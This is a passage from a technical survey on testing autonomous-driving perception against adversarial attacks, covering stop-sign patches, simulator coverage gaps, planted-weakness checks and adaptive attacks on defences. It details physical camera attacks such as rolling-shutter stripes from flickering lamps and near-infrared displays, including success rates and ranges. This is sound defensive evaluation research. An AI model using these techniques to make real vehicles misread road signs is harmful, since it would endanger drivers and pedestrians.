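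The dispute continued over detectors, which must find a sign in the scene as well as label it, whereas a classifier only labels a picture. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (October 2017), Lu, Sibai and colleagues ran two detectors on the sticker team's images and videos. Both found the altered signs about as well as real ones. The classifier had received pictures cropped to the sign and resized to 32 by 32 pixels, which probably removed much of the effect of distance and angle. Lu and colleagues wrote that there was "currently no evidence" of patterns that could fool detectors and gave reasons why such patterns might not exist, but they didn't claim that detectors were immune.

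Two months later, the same group reported successful attacks in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017). They optimised a pattern over frames from videos of a camera approaching stop signs. Three patterns reliably fooled the detectors when the team inserted them into video, but two of them worked only occasionally when printed as signs. The third, which was much more extreme, hid the sign from the detector throughout a drive-by video, although poor contrast between the sign and a tree behind it may have helped. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) likewise found that the original sticker patterns were not enough to fool detectors and developed stronger ones.

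Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018) gave the clearest answer in *ShapeShifter*. They adapted expectation over transformation to a detector, printed three altered stop signs and drove towards each at 5 to 15 mph with a real stop sign beside it. The detector recognised the real sign in every frame, but recognised the altered signs in only 1 of 405, 0 of 445 and 0 of 367 frames.

Even these signs could easily have produced a null result. In indoor tests, all three failed at a viewing angle of 60° because the team had not simulated that distortion during the search. They also transferred poorly to other detectors. When Chen and colleagues showed photographs of one sign to seven of these, six found a stop sign in all 15 pictures. A team that had tested only those six would have missed a weakness that was almost total in the detector the attack was designed for.

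### Checks with a known answer

Carlini and colleagues compiled a checklist of common errors in 2019. Many of the checks compare attacks whose results should fall in a known order:

- An attack that takes many steps should do better than one that takes a single step.
- Doubling the number of steps should not raise the success rate. If it does, the search had not finished.
- Allowing larger changes should raise the success rate, and it should eventually reach 100%.
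- An attack that uses gradients should do better than one that doesn't, and both should do better than random noise.

In a driving simulator, the team could measure the size of the change by the patch's area and enlarge the patch until it covered the sign or filled the camera's view. If the car still behaved normally, either the test would contain an error or the car would not be relying on that camera. To compare the optimised search with random noise, the team would test random patches in as many simulated drives as the search had used.

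The checklist also recommends combining the results of attacks scene by scene. Suppose two attacks each make a car fail in 30 of 100 scenes, with no scenes in common. The car is then safe in at most 40 scenes, but someone who looked only at the average for each attack would think it was safe in 70.

Carlini and colleagues call the list "neither necessary nor sufficient" and warn against following it mechanically. Pintor and colleagues cite 13 defences, published after the list, whose evaluations still overestimated robustness.

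Researchers now automate many of these checks. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) still refers to the 2019 checklist, and uses AutoAttack because it has fixed settings, checks automatically for convergence and combines four different attacks. But fixed settings work badly against some defences. In tests by Pintor and colleagues, one version of AutoAttack's main method left a defence at 68% accuracy, while an attack adjusted for that defence reduced it to 1%. *Auto-ART* (2026) screens for hidden gradients before the full evaluation, partly by comparing white-box and black-box attacks. A white-box attack uses more information about the model, so if it does worse, the method is probably faulty. *Auto-ART* was tested on ten image classifiers, so a driving team would have to build its own version.

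### Planting a weakness

A more direct way to test a search is to give it something to find. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, alter the victim so that a working attack is certain to exist, then run the original attack on it. For each test image, they proceed as follows:

1. They generate many slightly altered copies of the image, well within the limit of the threat model, and some copies exactly at the limit.
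2. They keep the whole network except its last layer, and train a new last layer to tell the two groups apart. If it cannot do so perfectly, they skip the image.
3. The copies at the limit now get a different label from the original image, so each is a working attack that the threat model allows.
4. They run the original attack on the altered network and record whether it finds any working attack.
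5. They try about as many random changes, to see how easy the task was.

Researchers can test an attack by planting a weakness in the defended model and measuring how often the attack finds it. An attack passes if it succeeds on at least 95% of the images. For 11 of 13 published defences, the original attack failed this test. One attack found the planted weakness only 4% of the time, and when the researchers looked into why, they found an error in the evaluation code. After they corrected it and increased the number of steps from 20 to 75, the attack found the weakness every time, and the defence's robust accuracy fell from about 60% to 1% or less.

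The test wrongly passed the other two evaluations. In one, the evaluators had aimed a sound attack at the wrong label, so it sometimes corrected the classifier's mistakes. The altered network used in the test makes no mistakes on unaltered images, so the error had no effect there. In the other, random changes succeeded more than 75% of the time, so the test was too easy. A test can also be too hard, so Zimmermann and colleagues suggest starting with a hard version and making it easier until the attack almost always succeeds, then checking that random changes do much worse.

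An evaluation that fails the test is poor evidence that the defence is strong, but the failure doesn't prove that the defence is weak. Four of the improved attacks also failed the test, although they had broken the defences.

A driving team could build a similar test around the decision to brake. They would render a scene with many mild versions of a patch and some strong ones, then retrain the last layer of the agent's network to brake only for the strong ones. They would run the entire search, including the renderer, to see whether it found a patch that stopped the car. An easier option is to attack an agent with a known weakness. For example, a search designed to stop cars in CARLA should stop TCP. The uncorrected search by Wong and colleagues would have failed that check.

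The share of planted weaknesses that a search finds is a rough estimate of $s$, the chance that it finds a weakness the simulator can express. Suppose an evaluator initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the system is vulnerable, and a 90% chance that the simulator can express a real weakness ($c = 0.9$). If the search finds 4% of the planted weaknesses but no real one, the probability that the system is vulnerable falls only to 49%. If it finds 95% of them but no real one, the probability falls to about 13%. The estimate holds only for weaknesses that are about as hard to find as the planted ones, so the evaluator should plant several kinds.

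### Warning signs during the search

Pintor and colleagues define six indicators for checking an attack's records, each of which detects one known way a gradient-based search can fail. The last column of the table suggests how a team could apply each indicator in a driving simulator.

| Indicator | What triggers it | Check in a driving simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or the program cannot compute it | Confirm that a change to the patch changes the loss |
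| Unstable predictions | Tiny random changes move the loss by 10% or more on average | Repeat a drive with almost identical patches |
| Silent success | An earlier attempt worked but the final one doesn't | Save every patch and keep the best |
| Incomplete optimisation | The best loss still improved by at least 1% of its range over the last ten steps | Plot the best loss against the number of steps or drives |
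| Transfer failure | The attack works on the surrogate but not on the victim | Compare the images used for design with the engine's frames |
| Unconstrained failure | The attack fails even with no limit on its size | Allow a patch of any size and colour |

The order of the checks matters because some failures make the others pointless to measure. The team first checks the gradients and the stability of the predictions on a few examples. They then run the full attack, check for silent success, incomplete optimisation and transfer failure, fix any problems they find and repeat the attack. If it still fails and none of these problems appears, they remove the limits.

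Seven published defences had kept between 32% and 95% robust accuracy under the original attacks. Repairing the attacks with guidance from the indicators reduced all seven to 9% or less. The evaluations of these defences were already known to be wrong, so the result shows that the indicators can detect familiar errors, but not that they would detect new ones. The unconstrained check was also triggered for all six of the more recent robust models tested, which suggests that the attacks were getting stuck but doesn't show how much lower the true accuracy is. Pintor and colleagues warn that a stronger attack may exist even when no indicator is triggered.

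In a driving simulator, either a faulty search or a protective system can trigger the transfer check, so its result needs careful interpretation. A patch may work in the images used to design it but fail in the simulator because the engine draws it differently. It may also fool the model in the simulator but not affect the car, because a rule overrides the model. To tell these cases apart, the team should record the model's output on the engine's frames, the controller's command and the car's path. If the model's output doesn't change, the search or the renderer needs work. If the output changes but the command doesn't, something downstream is protecting the car. The team can then test the limits of that protection by replacing the model's output with the worst error they can think of.

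### What a credible null result must report

A team that reports finding no attack should give readers enough information to judge how hard it looked:

- The threat model, including the largest patch, where the attacker can put it, which sensors the attacker can alter, and whether the attacker knows the controller and rules.
- The objective, the number of steps, restarts and simulated drives, and any settings that the team tried and abandoned.
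- A plot of the best loss over time, to show whether the search had levelled off.
- The share of planted weaknesses that the same search found, and how random patches did on the same task.
- The success rate at increasing patch sizes, continuing beyond the threat model until the attack works.
- Results for each scene, with and without the patch, and the stage at which the patch's effect disappeared.
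- The code and the exact version of the agent, so that others can try a better attack.

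## Which real attacks can a driving simulator not show?

A planted weakness tests whether a search can find attacks that the simulator can draw. Even a perfect search will miss an attack that the simulator cannot draw, so the probability model treats coverage, $c$, separately from the quality of the search. Game engines leave out several processes inside real cameras, and researchers have exploited some of them in working attacks.

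### From the scene to the driving software

A game engine computes a finished picture of a scene. A real camera needs more steps, which Kühr, Hamad and colleagues describe in *SoK: Security of the Image Processing Pipeline in Autonomous Vehicles*. Light passes through the lens and a grid of colour filters to the sensor. A circuit reads the sensor, usually row by row, and a cable carries the readings to an image signal processor. This chip reconstructs the colours, adjusts the brightness and often resizes the picture before the driving software receives it.

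Of 42 security papers sorted by stage, 14 deal with objects and light in the scene, 15 with the lens and sensor, 5 with image preparation and 8 with the driving software. The first group includes printed patches and odd objects, which simulators handle best.

Different simulators, and different versions of the same simulator, leave out different things, so the documentation is worth checking. The last column of this table draws on the source code of CARLA's camera (*SceneCaptureSensor.cpp*, 2026), CARLA's *Sensors reference*, and NVIDIA's *Cameras*, which describes the company's RTX renderer.

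| Where the effect enters | What an attacker can exploit | What the documentation describes |
|---|---|---|
| Light outside the visible range | Many sensors respond to near-infrared light | CARLA: red, green and blue channels, plus transparency |
| Exposure timing | Each row of the image records a different moment | CARLA: one snapshot per frame. NVIDIA: an optional time offset for each row |
| Lens | Strong light reflects inside the lens and leaves false shapes | CARLA: lens distortion and a setting for the strength of lens flare. NVIDIA: lens distortion |
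| Electronics and moving parts | Radio interference corrupts rows, and sound disturbs the stabiliser or a movable lens | CARLA: no such setting in the camera code |
| Image processing | Colour reconstruction and resizing can create or reveal patterns | CARLA: a finished colour image |

### Stripes from a flickering lamp

Most driving cameras have a rolling shutter, which exposes the top row of the image first and each lower row slightly later. If a lamp flickers so quickly that people see a steady light, the camera can still expose some rows while the lamp is bright and others while it is dark, which leaves stripes in the image.

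Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles*, used this effect in an attack called GhostStripe. A lamp shines on a real traffic sign, and the stripes in the camera's image cause a classifier to misread it. For one colour, the value of the pixel in column $u$ and row $v$ is

$$I(u,v) = \rho \int_{v\,t_{ro}}^{v\,t_{ro}+t_{exp}} l(u,v)\,\big[\alpha + \beta f(t)\big]\,dt$$

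Here $t_{ro}$ is the delay between one row and the next, and $t_{exp}$ is how long each row collects light. The surface at that point has texture $l(u,v)$, the surrounding light has intensity $\alpha$, and the lamp has full intensity $\beta$. The lamp's setting at time $t$ is $f(t)$, between 0 and 1, and $\rho$ is the sensor's gain. The texture and the surrounding light don't change during the exposure, so the equation simplifies to

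$$I(u,v) = \rho\, t_{exp}\, l(u,v)\,\big[\alpha + \beta\, g(v)\big], \qquad g(v) = \frac{1}{t_{exp}}\int_{v\,t_{ro}}^{v\,t_{ro}+t_{exp}} f(t)\,dt$$

The stripes come entirely from $g(v)$, the lamp's average setting while row $v$ was collecting light. A renderer that computes every row at the same instant $t_0$ replaces $g(v)$ with $f(t_0)$, which is the same for every row. The lamp then tints the whole sign evenly, whatever flicker pattern the attacker chooses, so a search over all possible patterns in such a simulator would test only a range of even tints.

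The camera code in CARLA takes a single snapshot for each frame. It estimates an exposure time and uses it to blur moving objects, but this blur would not produce stripes from a stationary lamp that flickers. The RTX renderer also exposes all pixels together by default. It has an optional rolling shutter, but NVIDIA explains that each pixel then records a single instant, and that exposure times are planned for a later version. The documentation describes the option for moving objects, such as a propeller whose blades look bent, and doesn't mention lamps that flicker within a frame.

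Even if the renderer could draw such a lamp, its stripes would be perfectly sharp at any exposure setting, whereas real stripes blur as the exposure gets longer. The camera used by Guo and colleagues starts a new row every 30 millionths of a second. With an exposure of 1/1000 of a second, each row is still collecting light when the 33rd row below it starts. At 1/250 of a second, the overlap grows to about 133 rows, so neighbouring rows collect almost the same light and the stripes blur together. In a 1:10 scale model of a road, the version of the attack that aims for a particular wrong label never succeeded at 1/250 of a second. A simulator that modelled row timing but not exposure time would probably have shown successes there, so modelling an effect only partly can make an attack look stronger than it is.

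Some newer driving simulators go further than CARLA in modeling rolling shutters. NVIDIA's *Sensor Models* lists a shutter type for each camera in its reconstructed driving scenes, with a choice of four rolling directions or a global shutter. Rubloff reports in *NVIDIA Unveils AlpaSim at CES* that AlpaSim, an open-source driving simulator, draws its images with 3DGUT, a rendering method that can handle rolling shutters. But drawing each row from a slightly different camera position reproduces only the distortion caused by the car's own movement. To reproduce GhostStripe, a simulator must also change the lighting from row to row.

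The attack worked on a real road. Guo and colleagues drove a car past a stop sign at about 10 km/h in partly cloudy daytime weather, using a camera model from the reference hardware of Baidu's Apollo platform. Without the attack, the classifier classified the sign correctly in every frame. Random stripes had almost no effect.

| Version of the attack | Share of frames with one consistent wrong label, best run | Average |
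|---|---|---|
| Untargeted (any wrong label will do) | over 94% | about 50% |
| Targeted (the label "priority road") | over 97% | 83% |

The paper's introduction quotes figures from the best runs, but the averages are a better guide to what an attacker could expect. The untargeted version averaged 81.5%, counting every frame with a wrong label even if the labels kept changing. These are component-level results, and Guo and colleagues did not test whether a car would run the sign. They considered simulation probably the only safe way to find out, but the simulator would first have to be able to render the stripes.

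### Light that people cannot see

Camera sensors respond to near-infrared light, with wavelengths from about 780 to 1,000 nanometres, whereas human vision ends at about 760. Many cameras have a filter that blocks near-infrared light, but others have none because infrared light helps them capture images in the dark.

A renderer with three colour channels stores the light from each surface as amounts of red, green and blue. A lamp that emits only near-infrared light has a value of zero in all three, so the renderer draws it as if it were switched off. An attack that uses such a lamp therefore has no effect in the simulator, whatever the lamp's position or shape.

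Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026) tested a real attack of this kind in *The Spectrum Strikes Back* by putting a spinning infrared display in front of a traffic sign. The display looks almost transparent to a person, but a camera that doesn't filter out infrared records a bright magenta shape. They filmed a stop sign from four distances and tested 12 models on the images (ten classifiers and two detectors). The results below are for a display 30 cm across showing a full circle.

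| Distance | Models that failed in more than half the frames | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 1 of 12 | 13% |
| 10 m | 7 of 12 | 59% |
| 15 m | 10 of 12 | 83% |
| 20 m | 10 of 12 | 84% |

One of the ten models that failed at 15 and 20 metres also made errors there with the display switched off, so its failures are weak evidence of the attack's effect. The other nine recognised the sign almost perfectly with the display off. The attack was strongest at the distances where a car travelling at 30 to 35 mph has to start braking. Most models recovered by five metres, which would be too late to stop. The team tested only the models, so it is unknown whether a car would miss its stop.

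They also drove a camera towards a speed-limit sign in an indoor car park at no more than 10 km/h. Over five runs and seven classifiers, the share of misread frames ranged from 23% to 98%.

The attack works only in dim light, because in bright daylight the camera's exposure is too short to capture the whole shape. It also requires a camera without an infrared filter. When the team added a filter to the same sensor, its success rate against the two models they tested fell from 100% to zero.

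Leaving the infrared channel out of a simulator therefore makes no difference for this attack if all of the car's cameras have effective filters. But if the car has an unfiltered night camera, the simulator cannot show an attack that fooled most of the models tested. Coverage depends on the simulator, the victim and the threat model together, so no single value of $c$ applies to CARLA.

### Lenses, cables and image processing

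Simulators model lens effects mostly to make images look realistic. Light projected at a real camera can reflect inside the lens and create a false shape elsewhere in the image, and the camera-pipeline survey includes an attack that does this deliberately. CARLA's lens-flare setting is a single number for the strength of the flare. It doesn't specify where a false shape would appear, which depends on the glass in the particular lens and the direction of the light.

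Other attacks interfere with the camera or its data instead of changing the light from the scene. Sound can shake the movable lens of a camera with variable focus. It can also disturb the motion sensor in an image stabiliser, so that the stabiliser corrects for movement that never happened and blurs the picture. Radio interference can corrupt the data on its way from the sensor to the processor. Making a simulator's towns, weather or lighting more realistic doesn't add these attacks, because they start after the light has reached the camera.

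Whether a simulator can show an attack on image processing depends on where the processing happens. The survey describes pictures that look harmless at full size but turn into something else when a program shrinks them. If the driving software shrinks them, a simulator reproduces the effect because it runs the same software. If the camera's chip shrinks them, the simulator leaves out the effect unless someone has copied the chip's method, which manufacturers often keep secret. The same goes for false patterns that arise when fine lines in the scene interact with the sensor's grid of pixels.

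### Adding an effect once it is known

Engineers can arguably add any of these effects to a simulator once they know about them. GhostStripe's stripes, for instance, are fairly easy to add. The second form of the equation requires only one picture of the scene without the lamp and one with the lamp at full strength. A program can then mix the two row by row according to $g(v)$.

Guo and colleagues used this approach to design the attack, and its predictions were reasonably good. They predicted that the untargeted version would make 87.2% of the labels wrong, and it averaged 81.5% in road tests. They predicted 100% success for the targeted version, which averaged 83%.

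Liao, Yan and colleagues, in *Is Your Autonomous Vehicle Safe?*, added the effect of electromagnetic interference to 10,000 driving photographs. When interference destroys a row of data, the processor assigns the wrong colours to the rows that follow, and coloured strips appear across the image. The researchers imitated this by swapping colour values in chosen rows. Producing that many images with real interference would have been very laborious. On city streets, mild interference reduced one model's detection score from 0.769 to 0.683. On highways, the drop was about twice as large, from 0.742 to 0.575.

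They checked the imitation against 300 real images, made by photographing 100 pictures under three strengths of interference. They found no significant difference in how much the real and simulated strips reduced the scores of a range of detectors, with the lowest of nine p-values at 0.373.

This is encouraging, but once again, failing to find a significant difference doesn't show that there is none. The test covered only a small number of detectors and may have had too little data to detect a difference. A better test would set the largest acceptable error in advance and check whether the actual error is smaller. The team also copied the number and position of the strips from the real images, so the comparison supports the way the method draws a strip but can't show whether the method predicts how many strips a real attacker would cause.

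Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test in *Phantom Menace*, using models that control a robot arm from camera images and spoken instructions. They simulated six attacks on the cameras and two on the microphones, then carried out all eight on a real arm. One camera attack projects a distracting picture into the scene. The simulated results below are for its strongest setting, averaged over four sets of tasks.

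| Model | Simulated tasks completed, no attack | With projected light | Real tasks completed, no attack | With projected light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 39.3% | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 93.3% | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| pi0 | 94.2% | 91.2% | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| pi0-fast | 85.5% | 84.2% | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The paper reports strong alignment between the simulated and physical results, which is fair for some attacks but not for projected light. Strong blurring, for example, ruined OpenVLA's performance in both settings. Under projected light, three of the four models seemed almost unaffected in the simulator, but on the real arm the same three completed a combined 2 of 30 tasks.

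The simulator could render this attack, and the researchers had based it on recordings of a real projector, but the simulated results were still falsely reassuring in three cases. The cause is uncertain. The real task differed from the simulated ones, and the real light may have been stronger. The simulation also lays a semi-transparent picture over an image the camera has already taken, whereas a real projector changes the light that reaches the camera, which may then adjust its exposure. Whatever the cause, a team that adds an effect to a simulator has to compare its strength with that of the real effect before treating a failed attack as evidence of robustness.

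Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues had a milder version of this problem. They pasted photographs of their infrared display onto a picture of the sign to decide where to put it. This simulation identified an effective position. With the display there, one classifier failed in every frame from five metres, but with the display elsewhere on the sign it failed in only 1.45%. The simulation was less good at predicting which wrong label the classifier would give. The most common wrong label for the stop sign was "road work" in the simulation but "no vehicles" in the physical test. The team attributes the difference mainly to the sign's red, which looked different in the simulation. Someone using the simulation to judge the danger of the mistake could have reached the wrong conclusion.

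### Effects that nobody has found yet

Adding known effects to a simulator lets it show more attacks, but not those that nobody has thought of. Even a complete list of published attacks includes only what researchers have looked for and found. The camera-pipeline survey found no attack or defence paper that considered the sensor's colour filters, even though carmakers often use unusual ones. The filters may not be exploitable, or nobody may have tried to exploit them.

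How a team adds an effect to a simulator also determines which future attacks it can show. Guo and colleagues describe an attack published in 2021 by Sebastian Köhler and others, in which a laser shines into the camera's lens. Köhler's team recorded the resulting rolling-shutter patterns in a dark room and laid them over driving images. A simulator that copied those recordings would have covered the laser attack but not GhostStripe, in which the stripes appear only on the lit sign. A simulator that computed when the camera captures each row of the image, and let the lamps change between rows, could have shown GhostStripe three years before its publication. Modeling the cause is therefore usually better than overlaying a recording of its effect, although it takes more work and more knowledge of the camera.

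A team can estimate how well a simulator handles unforeseen attacks by checking a past version of it against attacks that researchers later demonstrated on real hardware. The team counts how many of those attacks the old version could have rendered at the right strength. If it could have rendered 12 of 20, 0.6 would be a reasonable starting value for $c$. This estimate would probably be too high, because researchers often use the same simulators and tend to discover attacks that those simulators can render. It would still be better than an estimate based on the attacks the developers had in mind, since the simulator handles all of those by design.

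### Are these attacks too impractical to matter?

Criminals may not bother with flickering-lamp attacks, because covering the sign with a bag would be easier. The targeted version of GhostStripe needs a device attached to the victim's car. Both versions need details of the car's camera, affect one car at a time and work less well when direct sunlight falls on the sign.

The survey rated published attacks using ISO 21434, a cybersecurity standard for road vehicles. Each rating is a score for the harm an attack could do multiplied by a score for how feasible it is, scaled from 1 to 5. Of the 15 attacks on the lens and sensor, six were rated high (4 or 5), including four of the seven that use the rolling shutter. Of the six attacks that place printed images, stickers or specially made objects in the scene, four were rated low and two medium, in most cases partly because the attacker needed full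 knowledge of the victim's model.

By those ratings, a team that tests only patches and dismisses sensor attacks as exotic has its priorities backwards. But the ratings are the researchers' own judgements and cover only a few papers. They also don't account for what attackers want, and someone who wants to cause a crash may prefer the simplest method.

The objection is clearly right for some attacks. Five of the 15 sensor attacks received low ratings, and the two that use sound to disturb a lens worked only from less than ten centimetres away. A team can reasonably leave these attacks out if it says so in the threat model. Its robustness claim then covers fewer attacks, and readers can decide whether they agree with the exclusions. If a team leaves an attack out only because its simulator can't draw it, the team hasn't judged whether the attack is practical.

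The practicality of a type of attack can also change quickly. The survey gave one infrared attack its lowest rating, partly because it worked only from within ten centimetres, and gave its highest rating to another that worked from up to ten metres. Earlier infrared attacks often needed powerful lasers, but the 2026 display uses ordinary low-power LEDs and fooled most of the models from 15 metres or more. A team that dismissed all infrared attacks because the first was impractical would have been mistaken.

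## What can a defence tested in simulation claim?

After finding a patch that stops a simulated car, a team will usually look for a defence. They might blur each camera frame, cover anything that looks like a patch, or retrain the detector on attacked images, and then test the same patch again. If the patch stopped the car in 80 of 100 drives without the defence and 10 of 100 with it, the defence has made that patch less effective in that simulator.

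The team designed the patch for a car without the defence. The success rate may have fallen because the defence removed the weakness, or because the patch no longer quite fits a weakness that is still there. Replaying the patch doesn't show which, so the result supports a claim only about the attacks the team tested.

### Defences against a fixed list of attacks

Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues (2024) built *CARLA-GEAR*, a tool that renders the same attacks in CARLA for every defence. They placed patches on billboards at nine roadside sites, three of which had two billboards, and on the back of a truck. They optimised each patch against one undefended model, then rendered 50 test images in three versions: with that patch, with a random patch and with no patch.

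Three of the defences (Z-Mask, FPDA and HyperNeuron) detect a patch by checking for unusually strong activity inside the network. They did well in most scenes but badly on two of the billboards and the truck. Z-Mask can also cover the patch, and another defence, LGS, smooths out areas of very fine detail. For one model that labels every pixel, the patch did little harm in six of the ten scenes, and the defences made the model less accurate in those scenes.

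Nesti and colleagues left out attacks designed to evade the defences, because their paper was mainly about the tool. The good results therefore don't show how well a defence would hold up against such attacks. The omission makes the bad results more convincing, because a defence that misses a patch not designed to evade it would probably do no better against one that was.

*Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested defences on recorded images, without a simulator or a moving car. One target was the network that OpenPilot uses to estimate the distance to the car ahead. The table gives the network's average error in metres under Auto-PGD, a strong attack. A positive error means the network placed the car ahead too far away.

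| Defence | Car 0 to 20 m ahead | 20 to 40 m | 40 to 60 m | 60 to 80 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5 | 8.4 | 8.1 | 8.5 |
| Blurring | 25.6 | 6.7 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| Random resizing, padding and noise | 5.0 | −0.2 | −11.6 | −21.3 |
| Training on a mix of attacks | 5.8 | 2.9 | 3.4 | 1.5 |
| Rebuilding the image with a diffusion model | 5.0 | −1.1 | −3.9 | −3.8 |

The random changes were among the best defences for nearby cars, but at 60 to 80 metres they more than doubled the size of the error. Training on a mix of attacks looks good throughout the table, but under plain random noise the retrained network placed cars 60 to 80 metres away an average of 43 metres too close, compared with an error of 0.14 metres for the undefended network. The diffusion model took one to two seconds per image, and a car travelling at 50 km/h covers 14 to 28 metres in that time.

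The other model attacked was a stop-sign detector, which Chen and colleagues retrained on images altered with the method Eykholt and colleagues had used for their stickers. This retraining made the detector much worse against a different attack. On stored images altered with a simple one-step attack, its detection score was 40.8%, compared with 72.7% for the detector without any defence.

The stop-sign detector scored 98.8% under Auto-PGD after blurring, which is poor evidence that blurring works because the attack barely affected the undefended detector, which still scored 95.1%. Random noise reduced the undefended detector's score to 70.5%. An optimised attack that is less effective than random noise is a warning sign on the checklist by Carlini and colleagues, although the noise may simply have been stronger here.

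Some defences fail because they were trained on only one style of patch. *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* (2025) trained two patch-removal programs on noisy-looking patches in CARLA. Both removed patches of that style perfectly but missed a mosaic pattern that resembled its surroundings.

### Attacking the defence

An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence it must overcome. Let $R(a)$ be the camera image that the simulator renders for a patch $a$, $V$ the victim model and $L$ the attacker's loss. The original search minimised $L(V(R(a)))$. If the defence $D$ processes each image before the model receives it, an adaptive search has to minimise

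$$L\big(V(D(R(a)))\big)$$

A team that runs this search in a driving simulator needs to do several things:

- Give the attacker the defence's code, settings and training method. A defence that works only while its design is secret supports a much narrower claim.
- Optimise through the defence. If the program cannot compute gradients through some step, the team can approximate that step or search without gradients. If the defence makes random changes, the team should average over many of them.
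- Render the new patches in the engine, because an adaptive patch may rely on different details from the old one. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) points out that an evaluation organised by DARPA, the US defence research agency, only added the patches to CARLA images digitally.
- Search again after every change to the defence, including a new threshold or another round of training. The old patches are still worth keeping as a starting point.
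- Include the defence's own actions among the attacker's goals. If the car pulls over whenever the defence reports a patch, an attacker who wants to stop the car only has to trigger the report.

The search can still fail, so the team should also plant a weakness in the defended car and check that the search finds it. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues warn in *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) that many robustness tests use mismatched models, unverified code and unequal amounts of computing. A defence could then look better than its rival because its attacker had less computing time.

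Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, ran adaptive attacks on defences for person detectors. LGS relies on patches having a lot of fine detail, so they optimised for smooth patches, which got past it fairly easily. The adaptive attacks also easily got past SAC, which uses a second network to find and remove patches. They hardly affected PAD, which relies on a large image-segmentation model.

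They attribute PAD's result partly to the difficulty of obtaining useful gradients through that model. This calls for caution because several defences that Pintor and colleagues tested earlier also had unhelpful gradients, and failed once the attack worked around them. PAD may be robust, or the search may have been too weak. The explanation for Z-Mask and another defence, Jedi, is more reassuring. According to Zheng and colleagues, both respond to properties that a patch needs to be effective, so a patch without those properties is also a weaker attack.

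### A benchmark with a fresh search

In *REAP*, Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2023) searched for new patches against every defended model. They started with 14,651 road signs in real street photographs and worked out the perspective and brightness a patch on each sign should have. To check the method, they compared its output with 44 pairs of photographs of 11 real signs in four settings, each pair showing a sign with and without a patch.

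The defence was adversarial training, which means training a detector on attacked images. The attacker had full knowledge of each detector and designed one patch for each type of sign. With a patch 10 inches (25 cm) square, a Faster R-CNN detector trained normally missed 15.4% of signs, up from 4.3% without a patch. The adversarially trained version missed 3.8%, up from 3.1%.

How well adversarial training protects a detector depends heavily on patch size. With two 10-by-20-inch patches on each sign, the adversarially trained version of another detector, YOLOF, missed 57.7% of signs, compared with 21.0% without patches. A claim that adversarial training protects YOLOF therefore has to specify the patch size.

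The researchers were surprised by how well the defence worked, so they tried stronger attacks. On a simpler version of the benchmark, designing a separate patch for each sign raised the attack success rate from 5.1% to 16.0% against the trained Faster R-CNN, and from 0.1% to 2.7% against another trained detector, DINO. The paper calls the rate for individual signs an upper bound on the success of any attack. This would be true if the search for patches were perfect, but a better search might find patches that this one missed.

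The trained DINO missed 9.4% of signs without a patch but only 1.8% with a small one. Hingun and colleagues suspect that it had overfitted to some of the patches used in training. If it had learned to treat a patch as a clue that a sign is present, a patch on a blank wall might make it detect a sign that isn't there. The benchmark would not show this, because it tests only whether patches make detectors miss or misread real signs. Hingun and colleagues describe adversarial training as effective against "the current practical patch attacks", but say they need more research before they can be fully confident.

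### When the ranking of defences changes

A simulator might overstate every attack and still be useful for choosing between defences, provided that it ranks them correctly. Hingun and colleagues compared their realistic benchmark with the simpler method common in earlier work, which pastes a clean drawing of a sign onto a photograph. These are the attack success rates for the small patch:

| Detector | Drawn signs | Real signs, realistic patch |
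|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 73.1% | 39.2% |
| Faster R-CNN, adversarially trained | 43.9% | 5.1% |
| YOLOF | 88.6% | 38.9% |
| YOLOF, adversarially trained | 73.4% | 12.7% |
| DINO | 56.9% | 28.0% |
| DINO, adversarially trained | 22.6% | 0.1% |

On the drawn signs, the ordinary DINO resisted the patch better than the adversarially trained YOLOF. On real signs, the trained YOLOF did better, and the order changed in the same way for both larger patch sizes. Adversarial training helped each detector in both tests, but the results on drawn signs greatly understated the benefit. Training reduced the patch's success rate against YOLOF by about a sixth on the drawn signs and by two thirds on the real ones.

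Zheng and colleagues found that defences ranked differently in digital and physical tests. In the digital tests, they added 94 types of patch to photographs and measured how well 11 detectors found people. The average score rose from 30.7% with no defence to 76.5% with NutNet, 76.1% with PAD and 75.9% with NAPGuard. The defences' worst scores were further apart, at 55.8%, 41.0% and 46.9% respectively. Because an attacker can choose the patch, the worst score is more relevant to security than the average.

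The team then printed 30 of the patches and recorded 540 frames at various distances, angles and light levels. Defences that had done well in the digital tests generally did well again. The exception was PAD, which now ranked below many defences it had beaten digitally. It still removed the patches, but it often mistook people for patches and removed them too. It also took about half a minute per image, which is too slow for use in a car.

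*PAD* (2024), which introduced the defence, had reported better results than Jedi and SAC on 1,100 photographs of printed patches. But the researchers had selected photographs in which the attacks worked relatively often, so a defence had a lot to gain by removing part of the picture. A test set with more harmless frames would also show how much a defence worsens results when it removes the wrong part.

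Two defences can rank differently in two tests for reasons other than the type of test. In the digital comparison, LGS averaged 71.6% and SAC 60.9%. In the CARLA images in *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense*, SAC removed noisy patches completely, while LGS removed only part of the attack. But the SAC used there had been trained on patches from the same environment. When Zheng and colleagues retrained SAC on their own collection, its score against one attack rose from 51.8% to 71.6%, so training may explain the difference as well as the simulator does.

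Physical tests also need an undefended control. Printing usually weakens a patch, so a team that tests only the defended system could credit the defence with a drop in attack success that printing caused.

### Assuming a stronger attacker than any real one

Better attacks make a claim of resistance more credible, but they never cover every attack. A proof can, if it covers a set of attacks that the team can describe exactly. The set doesn't have to match what real attackers can do. It only has to include everything that they can do, and it can include impossible attacks as well:

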